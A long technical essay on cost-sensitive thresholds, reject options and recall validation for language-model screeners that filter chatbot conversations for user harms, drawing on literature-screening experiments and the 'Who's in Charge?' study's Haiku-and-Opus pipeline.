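In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, even when that means acting as if the less probable case were true. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The loss from an error can also vary from case to case, as it does with the size of the payment. Missing a suicide plan is far worse than missing flattery, so a 1% chance of a suicide plan may justify a review when a 1% chance of flattery does not.

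Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although either refusal leaves the bank with the same cash. Similarly, reviewing a conversation takes the same effort whether or not it is harmful. If researchers count that effort in both cases, the threshold becomes the cost of a review divided by the full cost of a miss. The threshold is then 10% when a miss costs 10 times as much as a review and 1% when it costs 100 times as much, so the correction hardly matters for rare harms.

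The second-stage classifier matters more. If it recognises only 80% of the harmful conversations it receives, review prevents 80% of the loss, so a ratio of 100 has the effect of a ratio of 80.

The threshold also helps explain when to default to review. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, so there are 999 harmless ones for each harmful one. If a miss is worse than 999 needless reviews, researchers should review even a conversation they know nothing about, and exclude only those they have reason to think are safer than average. If a miss is less bad than that, they should review only conversations that are more suspicious than average. A conversation that leaves a screener uncertain is often more suspicious than average, so defaulting to review can be worthwhile even when a miss is less bad than 999 needless reviews.

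### Declining to decide

The default to review is related to the "reject option", which lets a classifier withhold a label. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) analysed this option for pattern-recognition systems. In the simplest version, each wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and each withheld label a penalty of *c*. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the best policy is to withhold a label whenever the most probable one has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. With *c* at 0.1, the classifier would label a conversation harmless if the probability of harm was below 10%, label it harmful above 90%, and withhold a label in between.

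An exclude-or-review screener needs only the lower of these limits, because it never labels a conversation harmful. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a version for errors with unequal losses, in which the classifier abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. If "harmless" is the only answer available, this threshold is the same as Elkan's.

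A screener only has to determine whether the probability of harm is above or below a threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) builds a reject option from classifiers that make this kind of yes-or-no decision. Choosing between EXCLUDE and REVIEW is similar, but an instruction to review "when uncertain" doesn't specify the threshold. One model might send a conversation with a 2% chance of harm to review, while another might exclude it. Researchers have to test a model to find out where its threshold is.

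These rules are optimal when the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has exact probabilities in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in them can make Chow's rule suboptimal. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, when a model cannot represent the true probabilities, the best version of the model changes with the cost ratio. A screener trained for a ratio of 10 may therefore be a poor choice for a ratio of 1,000, whatever its cut-off.

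Researchers can correct one common error. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations will give probabilities that are far too high for a corpus where harm is rare. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm):

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of harm in the corpus / odds of harm in the training data)

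A conversation that the classifier rates 90% likely to be harmful has odds of 9. If one conversation in 1,000 in the corpus is harmful, the corrected odds are about 0.009, or a probability of 0.9%. If excluding a harmful conversation is 100 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, this conversation is just below the threshold for review. The formula assumes that harmful conversations look the same in the corpus as in the training data, and that harmless ones do too.

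Teams that cannot agree on a ratio can limit the number of reviews instead. *Abstaining Classification* describes one such method, which minimises the loss from errors while keeping refusals to classify below a set rate. A limit still implies a ratio. If a team stops reviewing at conversations with a 0.25% chance of harm, it is treating a miss as about 400 times as bad as a needless review.

### An example with three bands

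Suppose a corpus of 100,000 conversations contains 100 harmful ones, and a screener sorts it into three bands.

| Screener's verdict | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful | Worth reviewing if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of harm | 70 | 2,000 | 3.4% | 29 needless reviews |
| Uncertain | 20 | 8,000 | 0.25% | 400 needless reviews |
| Confident of no harm | 10 | 89,900 | 0.01% | 8,990 needless reviews |

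If the screener sends only the first band to review, its recall is 70% and its precision is 3.4%. Defaulting to review adds the uncertain band, which raises recall to 90% but cuts precision to 0.9%. The number of conversations to review rises from 2,070 to 10,090.

The default finds 20 more harmful conversations but adds 8,000 needless reviews, or 400 for each extra harmful conversation found. It is worthwhile if a miss is more than 400 times as bad as a needless review. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, for example, the default reduces the weighted total of errors from the equivalent of 32,000 needless reviews to 20,000. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the default raises the total from 5,000 to 11,000. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, even the first band isn't worth reviewing, because 97% of the conversations in it are harmless.

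The burden of 400 reviews depends on who does them. If a language model does them at one cent per conversation, each extra case costs about $4 to find. If a person spends a minute on each conversation, finding one extra case takes nearly seven hours and means that a stranger reads about 400 harmless private chats.

The average over all reviewed conversations understates how many harmless conversations the default adds for each extra harmful one it catches. With the default, the screener sends 111 harmless conversations to review for each harmful one, but that figure includes the 70 cases it would have sent anyway. Likewise, readers can't tell from the published totals in *Who's in Charge?* how many severe cases the screener would have missed without its default.

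The uncertain band may also mix more and less suspicious conversations. Suppose it contains 20 harmful conversations, with 15 in a more suspicious part alongside 2,000 benign ones and five in a less suspicious part alongside 6,000. Finding each harmful conversation then takes about 133 needless reviews in the first part and 1,200 in the second. A team willing to do up to 400 needless reviews to find one more harmful conversation should review only the first part. It could do so with a numerical cut-off, but not with a screener that outputs only EXCLUDE or REVIEW.

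The default does not catch the 10 harmful conversations in the last band, because the screener confidently excludes them. Stronger wording might send some of them to review, but it would probably also send many of the 89,900 conversations that were correctly excluded. To catch confident misses without reviewing nearly everything, researchers have to make the screener better at recognising harm or add a second screener that makes different mistakes.

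### Experiments on wording

The closest experiment on such instructions comes from medicine, where researchers preparing a systematic review screen thousands of papers by title and abstract to find all the studies on a question. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024) had six language models repeat this screening for 23 published reviews in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date.

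Each model screened 800 records with six prompts. One supplied only the title. The other five supplied the title and abstract, with instructions that had no, mild, moderate, heavy or extreme bias towards inclusion. Stronger bias led the models to include more papers. Precision tended to fall as recall rose, with a correlation of −0.47.

The best wording differed between models. By the average of recall and specificity, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with no bias, Gemini 1.5 Pro with a heavy bias, and GPT-4o with an extreme one. With the heavily biased wording, GPT-3.5 Turbo found every relevant paper in the sample. An instruction tuned on one model may therefore be too weak or too strong for the model that replaces it.

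The team then ran five of the models, each with one chosen prompt, on about 119,700 records. Recall ranged from 0.756 to 1.000, but precision was only 0.004 to 0.096. Much of the fall in precision comes from the lower prevalence of relevant records. By design, about a third of the 800 records were relevant, compared with roughly 0.2% of the full collection.

Sanghera and colleagues also applied a default to technical failures. When a model repeatedly returned an error or an unreadable answer, they counted the paper as included. The *EUDAIMONIA* program instead dropped exchanges when it could not read its filter's answer. An instruction in the prompt has no effect on these failures, so researchers have to write the default into the program as well.

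### Later tests

In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (December 2025) tested newer models on two reviews. In the harder one, on early signs of psychosis, only 71 of 7,741 papers belonged in the final review, and most models missed many of those 71. The researchers rewrote the criteria for three cheap models, telling them to lean towards inclusion and, "When unsure, include", provided the study had the right kind of data.

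After the change, Grok 4 Fast found 60 of the 71 relevant papers instead of 31, so its recall rose from 43.7% to 84.5%. The number of wrongly included papers rose from 159 to 1,896, and precision fell from 16.3% to 3.1%. That is about 60 more wrong inclusions for each additional relevant paper. Gemini Flash found 39 relevant papers instead of 15, with 20 more wrong inclusions for each additional one. The results for GPT-5 nano are unclear because its recall rises from 14% to 37% in the paper's table but falls from 44% to 37% in the text.

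The wording may not account for all of the improvement. Godhwani and Benrimoh also reorganised the criteria and dropped one of the original grounds for exclusion. They kept a general rule that worked against the new default. The rule required the model to answer yes or no to every criterion and to exclude a paper that failed any of them, which left little room for uncertainty.

They also asked each model to state its confidence, but the answers were a poor guide to whether the model was right. In the harder review, the versions with the highest recall gave some of the least reliable confidence ratings. This is a problem for any instruction that begins "when uncertain", because it can work only if the model's uncertainty is related to its errors.

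*Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (May 2026) shows how differently models can respond to the same instruction. It tested five models on 500 records from a review of urban green space and mental health in poorer countries. Human reviewers had judged eight of the records relevant. Each model received the instruction "Be lenient", with the explanation that wrong inclusions were preferable to wrong exclusions.

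| Model | Relevant papers found (of 8) | Irrelevant papers included (of 492) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 149 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 10 |

These recall figures are very uncertain because there were only eight relevant papers. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true recall of 68%. The study also didn't include a version without the instruction to be lenient, so we can't tell how much it helped. But DeepSeek V3 clearly remained strict even with the instruction.

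DeepSeek V3 missed papers on well-being and emotions because it interpreted "mental health" narrowly. It also rejected studies of psychiatric and hospital patients as outside the general urban population. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a paper because it wrongly classified Serbia as a high-income country. These look like confident errors about definitions and facts, which leniency does not correct. The prompt may have contributed, because it also said that studies should focus "exclusively" on the topic.

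A second model can catch some of these errors. Sanghera and colleagues tried including a paper if either of two screeners chose it. Of the pairs they tested, 66 found every relevant paper among the 800 records, including 60 pairs of models and six that combined a model with a person. They also cite a trial in which single human reviewers caught 87% of relevant papers and pairs caught 97%.

Godhwani and Benrimoh had less success with this method on their harder review. A second screener helps only if it finds papers the first one misses. Grok 4 Fast paired with GPT-5 nano found 31 of the 71 papers, the same number as Grok alone. GPT-5 mini paired with Grok found 39, although GPT-5 mini alone had found 57. Adding a second model should never lose papers when the rule keeps every paper that either model selects, so GPT-5 mini must have answered differently the second time, unless there is an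 error in the data.

### Measures that count misses more heavily

Standard measures can make a lenient screener look worse even when it is the better choice. In the three-band example, defaulting to review lowers accuracy from 98% to 90% and cuts F1 by almost three-quarters, no matter how harmful a miss would be.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2026) examined whether 29 papers on screening literature with language models treated a miss as worse than a needless inclusion. Seventeen reported accuracy, which counts both errors equally. Five claimed to measure savings in work, but none subtracted anything for the relevant papers lost. Ten of the 29 did treat misses as worse, but the weight varied. One counted a miss as 30 times as bad as a needless inclusion, while another used a score that gives recall twice the weight of precision.

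Madeyski and colleagues propose a weighted version of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The ordinary MCC measures how closely a screener's decisions agree with the reference labels, from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. With *a* relevant papers caught, *b* needless inclusions, *c* misses and *d* correct exclusions, it is:

MCC = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*))

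The weighted version, WMCC, multiplies *a* and *c* by a chosen weight before applying the formula, so each relevant paper counts as several. The suggested default weight is 10.

They tested it on existing results from nine models and 24 software engineering reviews. Their most striking case is a review with 9,695 papers, of which 515 were relevant. The last column of this table gives the result of a simpler test, the number of needless inclusions plus the cost ratio times the number of misses.

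| Model | Relevant papers lost | Needless inclusions | Accuracy | Cheapest of the five if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.3% | 213 | 94.4% | Less than 1.18 needless reviews |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.9% | 331 | 94.3% | 1.18 to 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 1,743 | 81.7% | 7.2 to 248 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.9% | 7,598 | 21.5% | Never |
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 9,180 | 5.3% | More than 248 |

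Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate model but missed 63.3% of the relevant papers. Excluding every paper would have been slightly more accurate, at 94.7%. GPT-4.1 mini scored highest on the ordinary MCC and missed 43.9%, while GPT-4o scored highest on WMCC and missed 5.8%.

A model can also be too lenient. GPT-4.1 nano caught 20 more relevant papers than GPT-4o but wrongly included 5,855 more, and another option did better at every weighting of misses against needless reviews. Ministral 8B included every paper, so it saved no work. It would still be the best of the five if a miss were more than 248 times as bad as a needless review, because the other four would then miss too many relevant papers to justify the work they saved.

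That case is extreme, but selecting models by WMCC instead of MCC changed the choice in 12 of the 22 reviews where the comparison was possible, always to a model with higher recall. A weight of about 2.7 was enough to change the choice in half of those 12 reviews, and a weight of 7 was enough in all of them.

However, the weight in WMCC differs from the number of needless reviews that one miss counts as. In the review with 9,695 papers, WMCC ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4.1 mini once the weight passes about 3.3, but GPT-4o's errors add up to less only when a miss counts as more than 7.2 needless reviews. Researchers who know this number for their own work would do better to add up the errors directly, counting each miss as that many reviews. WMCC is more useful for checking whether a screener does better than guesswork.

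Madeyski and colleagues call a weight of 10 conservative, which is reasonable for literature reviews where a few per cent of papers are relevant. For rare harms, it is far too low to justify a default to review. In the three-band example, that weight gives a WMCC of 0.42 without the default and 0.26 with it, and the default scores higher only at weights above about 310.

Some misses also matter less than they seem to. In one of the studies that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, ChatGPT wrongly excluded 16 papers from one review and 35 from another, but only two and four of these, respectively, still counted as lost after the next stage. Reviewers presumably rejected most of the others after reading them in full. In the green-space test, reviewers also later rejected the one paper that GPT-4.1 missed and some of the five that DeepSeek V3 missed. If the harmful conversations in a screener's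 uncertain band are mostly mild or disputed cases, researchers should use a lower cost ratio for that band.

### From abstracts to conversations

Relevant papers and harmful conversations are both rare, and any that the first stage excludes never reach later stages. Telling a screener to lean towards review is therefore likely to raise recall and lower precision for conversations too. The size of the effect probably won't carry over, since it varied so much even between models screening the same abstracts.

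The rarer the harm, the more needless reviews it takes to find each extra case, even if recall and specificity change by the same amounts. If the new instructions for Grok 4 Fast had the same effect on both in a corpus where 0.076% of conversations were harmful, the rate *Who's in Charge?* reports for severe reality distortion potential, each extra case found would require about 730 needless reviews instead of 60.

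Conversations are also harder to judge than abstracts, which summarize what a study is about. The harm in a conversation may lie in one remark or build up over many messages. Some models may also have been trained on the papers they screened. One of Godhwani and Benrimoh's pairs missed 30 of 55 relevant papers behind paywalls but only two of 16 that were free to read. Age may explain part of the gap, because the older papers had shorter abstracts. But if that training helped, recall will be lower on private conversations that no model has been trained on. Madeyski and colleagues consider their own recommendations untested even for screening the full text of papers.

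A team that already defaults to review could measure the default's effect on its own data with little extra computation. It would run the same screener again without the default, then look up the second-stage ratings of the conversations that were passed on only with the default. Those ratings already exist, so only the screener has to be rerun. Dividing the number of harmless conversations in that group by the number of harmful ones gives the number of needless reviews per extra harmful conversation found, which the team can weigh against how bad it considers a miss.

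## Whether the measured recall holds for the whole corpus

A team has to know how many harmful conversations its screener misses before it can weigh those misses against needless reviews. The evidence for the screener in *Who's in Charge?* is one test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sharma's team ran both the screener, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 5,000 and used Opus's ratings as the reference labels. Haiku excluded 78.4% of the conversations.

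| Where Opus gave a moderate or severe rating | Share that Haiku excluded | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any form of disempowerment potential | 11.70% | 88.30% |
| Any amplifying factor | 9.01% | 90.99% |
| Any of the seven scales | 12.07% | 87.93% |

The last row is worse than both rows above it, which is possible only if Haiku keeps conversations that show both kinds of sign more often than those that show only one. Haiku also lost mild cases more often than moderate and severe ones.

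The paper doesn't give the number of conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe, so readers can't compute a confidence interval for the recall, but the reported percentages limit what that number could be. A rate of 9.01% requires at least 111 conversations (10 of 111), and a combined rate of 12.07% then requires at least 116 (14 of 116). Haiku passed only 1,080 of the 5,000, and these include 87.93% of the positives, so there were at most about 1,230 positives. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 81% to 93% with 116 positives, and from about 86% to 90% with 1,230.

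Either range would be a decent result if Opus's ratings were right and the rated conversations were typical of the corpus, but both assumptions are doubtful.

### Harms that both models overlook

The test measures how often Haiku keeps the conversations that Opus would flag. A harmful conversation that Opus overlooks can't count as a miss, even if Haiku excludes it.

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful conversations and the reference model finds 80 of them. The screener keeps 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Measured recall is 70/80, or 87.5%, but true recall is 70/100, or 70%. In general:

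true recall = reference recall × measured recall + (1 − reference recall) × screener's recall on the harms that the reference overlooks

If the two models' misses were unrelated, the screener would also keep 87.5% of the 20 harms the reference model missed, and the measured recall would be correct. The measured recall is too high when the models tend to miss the same conversations. In the table, the screener always keeps 70 of the 80 harms the reference model found, and only the correlation between the models' misses changes.

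| Correlation between misses | Kept of the other 20 | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.21 | about 14 | 87.5% | 84% |
| 0.44 | about 8 | 87.5% | 78% |
| 0.76 | 0 | 87.5% | 70% |

The two middle values come from research on language models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A panel of *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges, or about 3.5 here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models on whether one statement follows from another, using questions that 100 people had each answered. The nine models were equivalent to about two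 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares cheap specialised graders with general language models, a pairing closer to Haiku and Opus. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one cheap grader, even at high effort, and using the two kinds in sequence improved results only slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such shared errors distort a test. A model that grades weaker models overstates their accuracy because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company, and Opus and the smaller Haiku come from the same company.

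None of this research is about screening for harm, and Sharma's team did not measure how much Haiku's and Opus's misses overlap. The correlations show only that a gap of several percentage points would be unsurprising.

The published rates of harm are the same whichever row of the table is true. A harmful conversation enters the count only if both models flag it, so the pipeline finds 70 in every row. Correcting that count by dividing it by the measured recall would give 80 instead of 100. The screener's true recall matters more to someone who plans to re-rate the passed conversations with a better model.

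False positives from Opus can also make Haiku's recall look lower than it is. Suppose Opus flags 100 conversations, 20 of them harmless, and Haiku keeps 76 of the 80 harmful ones and 12 of the harmless ones. Measured recall is 88%, although Haiku kept 95% of the harmful conversations. Opus did make such errors in the main study. Among 539 conversations it flagged because users treated Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was users making Claude defer to them, which is the reverse. Sharma's team suggests that the screener may reduce false positives but did not test this.

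### Fifty conversations and one labeller

To check Opus, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus matched 74.29% of them exactly and came within one level on 96.29%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched slightly more of them exactly (75.71%) but came within one level on only 90.29%. The team chose Opus because it made fewer errors of two or more levels.

These figures don't give Opus's recall. The paper doesn't report how many of the 90 mismatches were too low, and only those can hide harm. The "within one level" measure also accepts errors that matter here, since a moderate case that Opus rates as mild counts as close but is no longer a positive in the screener test.

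The 74% exact agreement has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if all 350 ratings are independent, and nearly 12 points if the seven ratings of a conversation tend to be right or wrong together. With a single labeller, readers also can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from unclear definitions. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so 74% may be close to what any second rater would achieve, though the clinicians' task was different.

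The team used earlier versions of its classifiers to pick the 50 conversations so that enough of them would look severe. This was sensible, because 50 random conversations would probably have included no severe distortion. But harms that the models don't detect are in the conversations they rate "none". If the labeller read 12 of those and found no harm, as many as 22% of all conversations rated "none" could still contain one.

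Models also helped write the definitions. A language model summarised how feedback conversations related to empowerment, and the team grouped the summaries and combined them with its own reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 then generated examples for a researcher to rate until the model judged the boundaries between levels clear. If the models and the researchers all missed a kind of harm, the definitions used by both Opus and the human labeller may have left it out.

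The evidence is weakest for the classifiers that look for signs that harm actually happened. The team adjusted the classifiers' instructions until the results matched its own judgement on a handful of positive examples. It found no examples of distorted value judgments, so nobody knows whether the classifier for these can recognise one. The study reported no such cases in 1.5 million conversations, and the team rightly warns against taking this as evidence that there were none.

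### Rated conversations and ordinary traffic

No one read the raw text of the 1.5 million conversations. When a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's ID, and may use it for research. The human check therefore had to use these feedback conversations.

Anthropic had followed the same practice before. Its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that three people labelled 100 conversations that users had shared through feedback or bug reports. They agreed with Claude on 93.9% of decisions about whether a conversation was mainly content creation, which the study screened out. Anthropic's restriction of human reading to shared conversations is a policy choice, not a technical limit. To validate the tool behind both studies, described in *Clio*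 (2024), raters compared 200 conversations with their summaries, and half of those were random conversations from ordinary traffic. Even without the restriction, human reading would find few rare harms. A random hundred conversations would have only about a 7% chance of including one with severe reality distortion potential.

The privacy rule does not explain why the screener test used feedback data, since only models had to read those 5,000 conversations. Anthropic had already run a similar check on ordinary traffic in 2025, when Claude looked for emotionally significant conversations in a random sample of 116,015. Of those it found, 86% also fell into at least one of the study's categories. The rest often concerned medical information, dreams or poetry, which the study left out on purpose. However, the sample contained only conversations that the content-creation screener had let through,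 so the check could not detect any that the screener had wrongly excluded. The same small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, also made both judgements.

Users who click a thumbs button are not typical. Sharma's team notes that they may do so mostly when Claude has been notably helpful or bad, and advises against comparing rates in feedback data with rates in general traffic. Haiku passed 21.6% of the feedback conversations but only 7.35% of ordinary ones. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer relevant conversations, but Haiku would also pass fewer if it recognised a smaller share of the relevant ones. We can't tell these explanations apart from the pass rates alone.

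Recall would be lower in ordinary traffic than in the test data if the harmful conversations in ordinary traffic were harder to recognise. Suppose a screener keeps 92% of harmful conversations that are openly personal and 50% of those in which the harm is buried in work or study. If the buried kind makes up 10% of harmful conversations in the test data, measured recall is about 88%. If it makes up 40% of harmful conversations in ordinary traffic, recall there is about 75%.

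The test texts may also differ in length from those in the whole corpus. In its analysis of feedback over time, the team used only the part of each conversation before the rated message. If the screener test did the same, Haiku did not have to look for warning signs in what the user wrote afterwards.

Running the test on ordinary traffic would avoid these differences, but Opus's errors would distort the measured recall more. Among 100,000 ordinary conversations, about 76 would have severe reality distortion potential. If Opus also wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, it would add about 100 false positives. A screener that kept 72 of the 76 real cases and seven of the false positives would have a measured recall of only 45%, although its true recall was 95%. A useful test would need people, or at least a more careful model, to check the conversations on which Haiku and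 Opus disagreed. People would also have to label an audit sample of conversations that both models had cleared. Anthropic could do this with feedback data under its present rules.

### What an average can hide

The overall recall combines seven scales, some of which contribute far more cases than others. The study grouped its moderate and severe cases by shared features, and the sizes of those groups roughly indicate how many such cases a test set would contain.

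| Scale | Moderate or severe cases grouped in the main study | Expected in 5,000 ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 31,222 | 104 |
| Action distortion potential | 13,172 | 44 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 7,883 | 26 |
| Reality distortion potential | 7,200 | 24 |
| Attachment | 4,150 | 14 |
| Reliance and dependency | 3,850 | 13 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 539 | 2 |

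Feedback data probably contain more of each, perhaps several times more. Even so, recall for amplifying factors mostly measures how well Haiku detects vulnerability, and the test may have included only a few users who treated Claude as an authority. Haiku could miss every case of a harm that made up 3% of the positives and still reach 87.9% recall overall by keeping 91% of the rest.

The paper's chart shows the losses for each scale and severity level, but not the number of cases behind them. The paper gives no breakdown by language, length or topic. If 85% of harmful conversations were in English and Haiku kept 93% of those but only 60% of the others, its overall recall would still be 88%. The check on Opus covered only English, so it can't rule out a similar weakness in the reference labels.

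*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat a model's judgements as correct or apply rough fixes, and that results can be biased when the model is more accurate on some parts of the data than others. Its method accounts for the model's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate, and can use different rates for different parts of the data. For rare harms, someone would first have to find enough cases in each part to measure those rates.

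### Twelve out of twelve

A screener can also do well on a test because its designers used the test cases to write its instructions. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. They searched 11,429 programming conversations from WildChat for users who assumed that the chatbot could do something it couldn't, such as open a link or run code. For the revised version of the study, they screened the corpus in June 2026 with instructions that false positives were acceptable but missed positives were not.

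The team collected 12 clear examples, one or two for each of eight misconceptions, and reworded the instructions until the screener found all 12. They describe the result as "recall on the tuning set rather than on held-out data". Even finding 12 out of 12 fresh examples would show only that recall was probably above 78%. The researchers also agreed on the examples they used, and a screener may do worse on ambiguous cases.

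The instructions quoted some of the examples, so the team replaced the quotations with paraphrases to check that the screener wasn't simply matching phrases. It still found all 12. The team also used the test to choose a model. Gemma 3 27B found every example, but only by flagging 82 of the 96 possible pairs of conversation and misconception. The team chose gpt-oss-120b, which found all 12 in each of ten runs while flagging 17 to 20 pairs per run. Because the flagged pairs varied between runs, screening the corpus again might produce a somewhat different set of conversations.

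Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rechecked the 2,080 pairs that gpt-oss-120b had flagged in the corpus and rejected about half. No person reviewed the rejected pairs. In a later comparison on 30 conversations, under stricter instructions, Sonnet missed 11 of the 23 labels that most human annotators had applied, so some of the rejected pairs may well have been real. The annotators read nearly all the remaining conversations and, after removing duplicates and text in other languages, confirmed misconceptions in 450.

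That is 3.9% of the corpus, whereas an earlier reading of 500 random conversations found possible misconceptions in 10%. Part of the gap exists because the earlier reading covered three more categories and applied looser rules. The rest could be conversations that the screening missed, so O'Brien and colleagues present their counts as lower bounds, not prevalence rates.

Sharma's team tested its screener on far more conversations, 5,000 in all. The team describes the 50 conversations used for the human check as held out, meaning not used for development. It doesn't describe the 5,000 that way, and it had used feedback data from the same source to develop its definitions.

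### When an uncertain recall is good enough

Sharma's team can reply that Haiku is least likely to miss the most important cases. Severe cases are usually easier to recognise, and in the test Haiku kept a larger share of them than of the mild ones. But the number of severe cases on each scale may have been very small. At the rate in ordinary traffic, 5,000 conversations would contain about four with severe reality distortion potential. If the feedback sample had 12 and Haiku kept them all, its recall on such cases could still be as low as 78%.

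A lower bound can also be enough to support a claim. *Who's in Charge?* estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. If the point is that low rates still affect many people, missed conversations strengthen it as long as they outnumber Opus's false positives. The team also warns that its figures are not high-precision estimates and describes its rates of actual harm as probable lower bounds.

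The claim that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations needs more support, because the measured rate leaves out cases the pipeline misses. For reality distortion, measured at 0.076%, the claim holds only if the pipeline catches at least 76% of severe cases (ignoring false positives). Opus would have to recognise at least 86% of all severe cases if Haiku keeps 88% of the ones Opus would recognise, or at least 80% if Haiku keeps 95%. The claim is plausible, but the check on 50 conversations doesn't show that Opus reaches either figure.

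Uneven recall is less likely to explain large differences between groups than small ones. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was at least eight times as common in conversations about relationships as in those about software development. For misses alone to explain that, a pipeline that caught 88% of the relationship cases would have to catch no more than 11% of the software cases. Severe distortion potential was only 1.6 times as common for beliefs as for value judgments, and the true rates would be equal if the pipeline caught 90% of the former and 56% of the latter.

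## How screening changes the work of later classifiers and human annotators

A screener that wrongly excludes one harmful conversation in ten can still make the final results more accurate, because it leaves the second-stage classifier far fewer harmless conversations to flag by mistake. The volumes in *Who's in Charge?* show how large this benefit could be. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 1,140 conversations severe for reality distortion potential. These were 0.076% of the whole sample but about 1% of what the screener passed on, so severe cases were almost 14 times as common in the conversations Opus read as in the whole sample.

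Suppose all 1,140 were real, the screener missed another 127, and Opus catches every severe case it reads but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. On the whole corpus, Opus would find 1,267 real cases and raise about 1,500 false alarms, a precision of 46%. After screening, it would find 1,140 real cases and raise about 110 false alarms, a precision of 91%. Screening would therefore lose 127 real cases but avoid nearly 1,400 false alarms.

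The figure of 110 depends on the two models making unrelated mistakes. The screener passed about 7.3% of harmless conversations, so if the mistakes are unrelated, it also passes about 7.3% of the ones that Opus would wrongly flag. The true share is probably higher, because some harmless conversations, such as a thriller about a character under surveillance, could look like delusions to both models.

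| Share of Opus's false alarms that the screener passes on | Real cases found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screener | 1,267 | 1,498 | 46% |
| 7.3% (unrelated mistakes) | 1,140 | 109 | 91% |
| 50% | 1,140 | 749 | 60% |
| 100% | 1,140 | 1,498 | 43% |

In the last row, screening makes precision slightly worse, because it removes some of the real cases and none of the false ones.

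Sharma's team did not test whether screening reduces false positives. This could be checked by reading the between 14 and 150 feedback conversations that Haiku excluded and Opus rated moderate or severe. If most are harmless, the screener is removing Opus's false alarms, but if most are harmful, the gain in precision is small.

In Akpinar and colleagues' detector, putting a simple model in front of the LLM judge raised precision from 0.801 to 0.860. The simple model passed on only 27% of the pairs, so precision should have risen to roughly 0.94 if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The two models probably raised many of the same false alarms.

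### Likelihood ratios

The effect of each stage is easiest to see in odds. A classifier's *likelihood ratio* is its recall divided by its false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations that it flags, or one minus specificity). For two stages with unrelated errors:

odds of harm after both flags = odds of harm in the corpus × screener's likelihood ratio × second stage's likelihood ratio

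In the example, the odds that a conversation has severe reality distortion potential start at 1 to 1,182. The screener keeps 90% of severe cases and 7.3% of harmless conversations, a likelihood ratio of about 12, which raises the odds to 1 to 96 among the conversations it keeps. Opus's assumed likelihood ratio of 1,000 then raises them to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

Defaulting to review when uncertain lowers a screener's likelihood ratio. In the invented corpus with three bands, the ratio is 35 if the screener passes on only the conversations it is confident are harmful, and 9 if it also passes on the uncertain ones. Whether this matters depends on the second stage. Suppose the second stage catches every harmful conversation it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The default then raises the real cases found from 70 to 90 and the false alarms from 2 to 10, which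 most teams would accept. If the second stage instead wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, false alarms rise from 100 to 500 and precision falls from 41% to 15%.

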